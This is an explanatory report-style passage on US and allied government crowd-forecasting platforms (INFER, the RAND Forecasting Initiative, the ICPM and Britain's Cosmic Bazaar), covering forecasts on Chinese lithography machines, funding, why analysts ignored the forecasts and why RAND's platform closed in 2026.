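A comparison with experts would be more informative, and RAND made one on a question about lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require. It also dominates the market for immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, which focus light through water. Export controls limit what China can buy, so its supply of AI chips depends partly on whether it can build its own lithography machines.

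The background to an earlier question from 2021, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips*, mentioned expectations that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) would have a machine for making fairly advanced 28-nanometre chips by the end of that year. The crowd was more sceptical on *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), giving only a 3% chance that SMEE would add any new lithography machine to its website that year, and SMEE added none.

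In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative posted two harder questions, written with Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND:

- The first asked whether any Chinese organization would, before 1 January 2026, make immersion DUV machines "capable of high-volume manufacturing (at least 140 wafers per hour)".
- The second asked whether one would, before 1 January 2030, "produce or sell" EUV machines that met the same description, with the threshold set at 90 wafers per hour.

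Forecasting closed on 30 November 2024. RAND said in advance that it would not score either question, because the people who wanted the forecasts were interested in a longer time horizon. That reason makes sense for the EUV question, but the DUV question had the same end date as the export-control question, which RAND did score. The archive preserves only scored questions, so it has no crowd forecast for either machine.

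RAND planned to compare the crowd with its own analysts. Its resulting report, *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, compares the crowd with a Delphi panel. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed, selected experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds. *Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing* notes that Delphi usually involves a narrower group than crowd forecasting and puts less emphasis on measuring and rewarding individual accuracy.

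According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which dates the report to 7 May 2026, the report found that the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate. The two groups also identified similar factors as important. The difference in accuracy can't mean much if it rests on these two questions, because only the DUV deadline had passed by then, and the answer to that question was almost certainly no. If so, the more accurate group on that question is the one that gave the lower probability, which could be due to caution as easily as knowledge.

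AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* argues that forecasts from RAND's platform and Metaculus are useful but sensitive to how questions are worded. Its example is a Metaculus question about a "fully functional" EUV machine, which a single prototype might satisfy years before any factory could use one. ASML had EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019.

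RAND's wafers-per-hour thresholds avoid part of this problem because an early prototype would not meet them. However, a machine could meet them without chipmakers using it. The wording also does not limit foreign parts, although Dang wanted to know whether China could do without foreign suppliers. China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from ASML machines.

The AI Futures Project asked instead when Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use. ASML and its customers took 23 years to get from the industry's first EUV consortium, in 1997, to commercial 5-nanometre chips in 2020. Adding 23 years to plausible starting dates for China gives 2038 if counted from its 2015 industrial plan, or 2044 if counted from a more serious push in 2021. A second method matches China's current prototype to an early ASML model and gives 2037 to 2039. For immersion DUV machines that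 can make 7-nanometre chips, the estimates centre on about 2035. These dates rest on the history of one company, and China could move faster because it already knows which approach worked.

Seemingly small changes in wording can therefore move the answer by years. According to press reports cited by the AI Futures Project, the Chinese company Yuliangsheng aims to mass-produce an immersion DUV machine for 28-nanometre chips as early as 2027, some eight years before the estimate for 7-nanometre chips. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that a state-backed company has already started production. Even if its machines had arrived before the deadline, they would have satisfied RAND's wording only if they were the immersion type and could process 140 wafers an hour.

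## Did governments use the forecasts, and why did the US platform close?

INFER and RFI delivered forecasts to US officials, but it is unclear whether any official made a different decision because of them. RAND closed the platform between March and August 2026 and gave no reason in the archive. Interviews with people who knew the ICPM suggest two reasons such platforms struggle inside government: no office had the job of using the forecasts, and few senior officials asked for them.

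### Who paid

The main known funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for ARLIS to develop two forecasting platforms to help answer policymakers' questions. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, dates the award to September 2021 in *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. Adam Russell, ARLIS's chief scientist, led the project. The US government funds ARLIS, but Russell's *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022) named only the Open Philanthropy grant as INFER's funding.

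In August 2024, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $3.4 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the gift as he chose and put it into a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff. Matheny had earlier managed ACE at IARPA and was the founding director of CSET.

The two awards total about $11.4 million. The first let INFER start without first securing money from an agency's budget, which the ICPM had failed to do. But an agency that gets forecasts free doesn't have to decide whether they are worth paying for, so its participation is weak evidence of how much it valued them. Agencies may have paid for some of the later work, since RFI said at the end of 2024 that it was preparing to serve new "government sponsors".

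### Who received the forecasts

INFER said it supported the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the State Department, among others. Russell promised that government policymakers would define the questions and that the forecasts would directly support policy guidance and decisions about resources.

Under RAND, forecasts reached officials less directly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that requests came from RAND's researchers and the policymakers they supported. Government clients received frequent reports that included forecasters' rationales.

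In its review of 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative described work for one unnamed government client. The client wanted forecasts on economic crises in South America and Africa, hostile action in the South China and Yellow Seas, China's AI technology and the conflict in Syria. The other projects were for RAND's own research teams, including one on Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election and another on security in Africa.

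The forecasts in these examples reached someone. RAND wrote that the forecasts for the government client were part of an effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events, but it named no decision that had changed. To show a change, we would need to know what an official planned to do before seeing the forecast and what the official did afterwards. Agencies rarely publish either, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect. A forecast can also be useful if it confirms an existing plan.

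### The classified sites

INFER's public site was supposed to be one of several. In September 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting platform in 2022. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) expected INFER to add two more sites later that year, for staff of the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

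INFER had apparently not opened any classified site by February 2024. In announcing INFER's move to RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified sites as a future goal, and RAND's archive covers only the public platform. An agency could have opened its own site without announcing it. If none did, analysts had no successor to the ICPM where the questions themselves could be secret.

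### Why analysts ignored the ICPM

The best evidence on this comes from Samotin and colleagues, who interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. All had used or knew about the ICPM and ACE. They had spent a median of 12 years in government, and their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers found most of them through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, then asked some to suggest others.

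| Barrier | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a probability |
| Ignorance of the platforms' accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to experiment |
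| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

Of the 25 interviewees, 60% is 15 people and 48% is 12, so the order of the top three barriers means little. The gap between those three and the other two is more reliable. The percentages come mainly from answers about how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, which is a slightly different question from why the ICPM failed. The sample also left out people who had never heard of the platforms, so it probably understates how common it was not to know about them.

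The top barriers reinforce each other. Analysts have little reason to cite a forecast that their readers don't want, and readers are unlikely to ask for something they never see. Several interviewees thought that one senior champion could change this by asking for crowd forecasts and funding them. One suggested putting some in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, because other offices would then want the same exposure. Another thought that a few stories of accurate forecasts that had affected senior officials' decisions would do more to encourage use than any rigorous study of accuracy.

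### The analysts' objections

Some of the resistance was reasonable. Samotin and colleagues treat doubts about accuracy as a lack of awareness, but the main public test of the ICPM depended heavily on how a few readers interpreted the written reports, so an analyst could be informed and still see little added value in the market. The evidence for ACE's polls was much stronger, yet none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use poll forecasts in finished intelligence reports.

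One interviewee objected that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is true of some decisions and false of others. Suppose that evacuating an embassy costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if an attack came. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above

10 / 100 = 10%,

so officials should evacuate at either probability. If evacuation costs 30, the threshold is 30%, and they should stay at 20% and leave at 40%. A more accurate forecast is valuable only when it might move the probability across the threshold.

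Samotin and colleagues answer that even the difference between 30% and 35% carries reliable information, and that in experiments differences this small influenced national security professionals' choices. These findings don't show how often real decisions are close to a threshold, which is what the objection is about.

Another interviewee complained that the platforms' supporters asked about things they could measure and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Strategic decomposition was meant to fix this, but the same complaint could still be made about questions like the one on LinkedIn's AI skills ranking.

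Intelligence readers also struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, which neither the ICPM nor ACE summarised systematically. The public platform did better, collecting 183,752 written rationales by RAND's count, roughly nine for every ten forecasts, and INFER included some of them in its reports to officials.

Scored forecasts also carried a career risk for analysts, because they leave a permanent record of errors, while a vague written judgement is much harder to mark wrong. Unless everyone is scored, those who volunteer expose themselves to criticism that their colleagues avoid. The market also gave junior and senior staff an equal say, which one interviewee thought threatened people whose status came from rank. That helps explain why managers did not push the method, although it is a poor reason to reject a forecast.

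One interviewee said that even willing analysts found the ICPM's forecasts hard to cite in a way that met the sourcing rules for finished reports. Another interviewee had dismissed the market's users as "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job".

### Proposals for fixing the problem

Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, published the paper by Ciocca and colleagues, which makes six proposals:

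- State likelihoods as explicit percentages.
- Build both a classified and an unclassified platform, potentially open to allies.
- House the platform in a central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence.
- Use a prediction poll instead of a market.
- Explain who made each forecast and why.
- Write the use of probabilities and forecasts into the standards for intelligence analysis.

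The case for percentages is strong, because a reader could easily take a phrase like "moderately likely" to mean something quite different from what the analyst meant. The intelligence community's 2015 standards define "likely" as anything from 55% to 80%, and when Ciocca and colleagues asked people what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%.

The proposal to build two platforms has less support. Of the 18 people who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both and three wanted only a classified one. The two papers seem to draw on the same interviews, so they should count as one body of evidence. Both report 25 interviews, Horowitz worked on both, and a remark about allies appears in nearly the same words in each. Open Philanthropy funded both INFER and the Perry World House paper, which makes one of the main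 arguments for platforms like INFER.

INFER already followed much of this advice. It was an unclassified poll that collected forecasts as percentages, along with the reasons for them, and accepted forecasters from other countries. But it was based at a university and then at RAND, outside the intelligence community, and analysts had no known obligation to respond to its forecasts.

Sixty percent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. A rule that applied only to disagreements would be less work, but it would tempt analysts to move towards the crowd to avoid explaining themselves.

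RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro later argued, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (11 May 2026), that forecasting should supplement the methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an adversary's point of view. If a scenario exercise produced three possible futures, for example, forecasters could estimate the chance of the events that would signal each one.

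This should worry analysts less than a system that seems designed to replace them. But supporters of crowd forecasting had been calling it a complement for years, and analysts still ignored it, since an optional supplement is easy to skip. One interviewee predicted that policymakers would continue to intend to read forecasts with no obvious bearing on daily choices, but would rarely do so.

### When and why RFI closed

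RFI was apparently still operating on 12 March 2026, when RAND (2026) announced a new head for its Global and Emerging Risks division and listed the Forecasting Initiative among the division's work. That list could have been out of date, so forecasting may have slowed before March. But the platform began a new season that year, which appears in the menu of a forecaster's profile page (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RUN_RWC*). By 1 August, RAND had replaced the site with a read-only archive and a notice that the initiative "has concluded".

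RAND gives no reason in the archive for closing the platform. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, had made it a two-year gift in August 2024. At about the time of the closure, on 30 March 2026, Coefficient Giving ended its Forecasting Fund, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. The timing would fit a loss of funding, but Coefficient Giving does not mention RFI in its notice about the fund. RAND could also have closed the platform because its priorities had changed or too few clients wanted the forecasts.

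### Platforms in other countries

Other European projects have tried to give governments crowd forecasts. The Czech research organisation České priority has run forecasting tournaments on questions from public institutions. The Swedish Defence Research Agency opened Glimt in 2025 to collect forecasts from the public about the war in Ukraine, for use by Ukraine's defence.

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar is the closest counterpart to the ICPM, because its forecasters come mostly from inside government. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for British intelligence analysis, runs it. Cosmic Bazaar opened in April 2020 as a prediction poll. Forecasters may use only public information, and the site ranks them by accuracy.

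The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. That is only about eight each, and around 200 people forecast regularly in a given month. Activity then picked up, and the total reached 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, according to Ciocca and colleagues. INFER (2023) reported that the platform had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023.

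Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many departments take part. They give no accuracy scores and no examples of decisions it affected. Participation is weak evidence of accuracy or influence. The ICPM had 4,300 forecasters, but its forecasts appeared in very few intelligence reports. A better argument for the British model is that the office responsible for analytic standards also owns the platform, whereas the ICPM never had a lasting owner of that kind.

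In February 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar agreed to post identical questions on topics such as biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. INFER's forecasters were mostly outside government and Cosmic Bazaar's mostly inside it, so comparing their accuracy could have shown whether officials forecast better than the public when both rely on public information. The announced comparison covered trends, disagreements and early warnings, but not accuracy. The announcement does not show whether Cultivate Labs supplied Cosmic Bazaar's software.

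The British government was still interested in crowd forecasting the following year. Between 23 August and 22 September 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers to offer ready-made crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The invitation did not mention Cosmic Bazaar, so the software could have been for that platform or for a new one. Such an invitation does not commit the government to buying anything.
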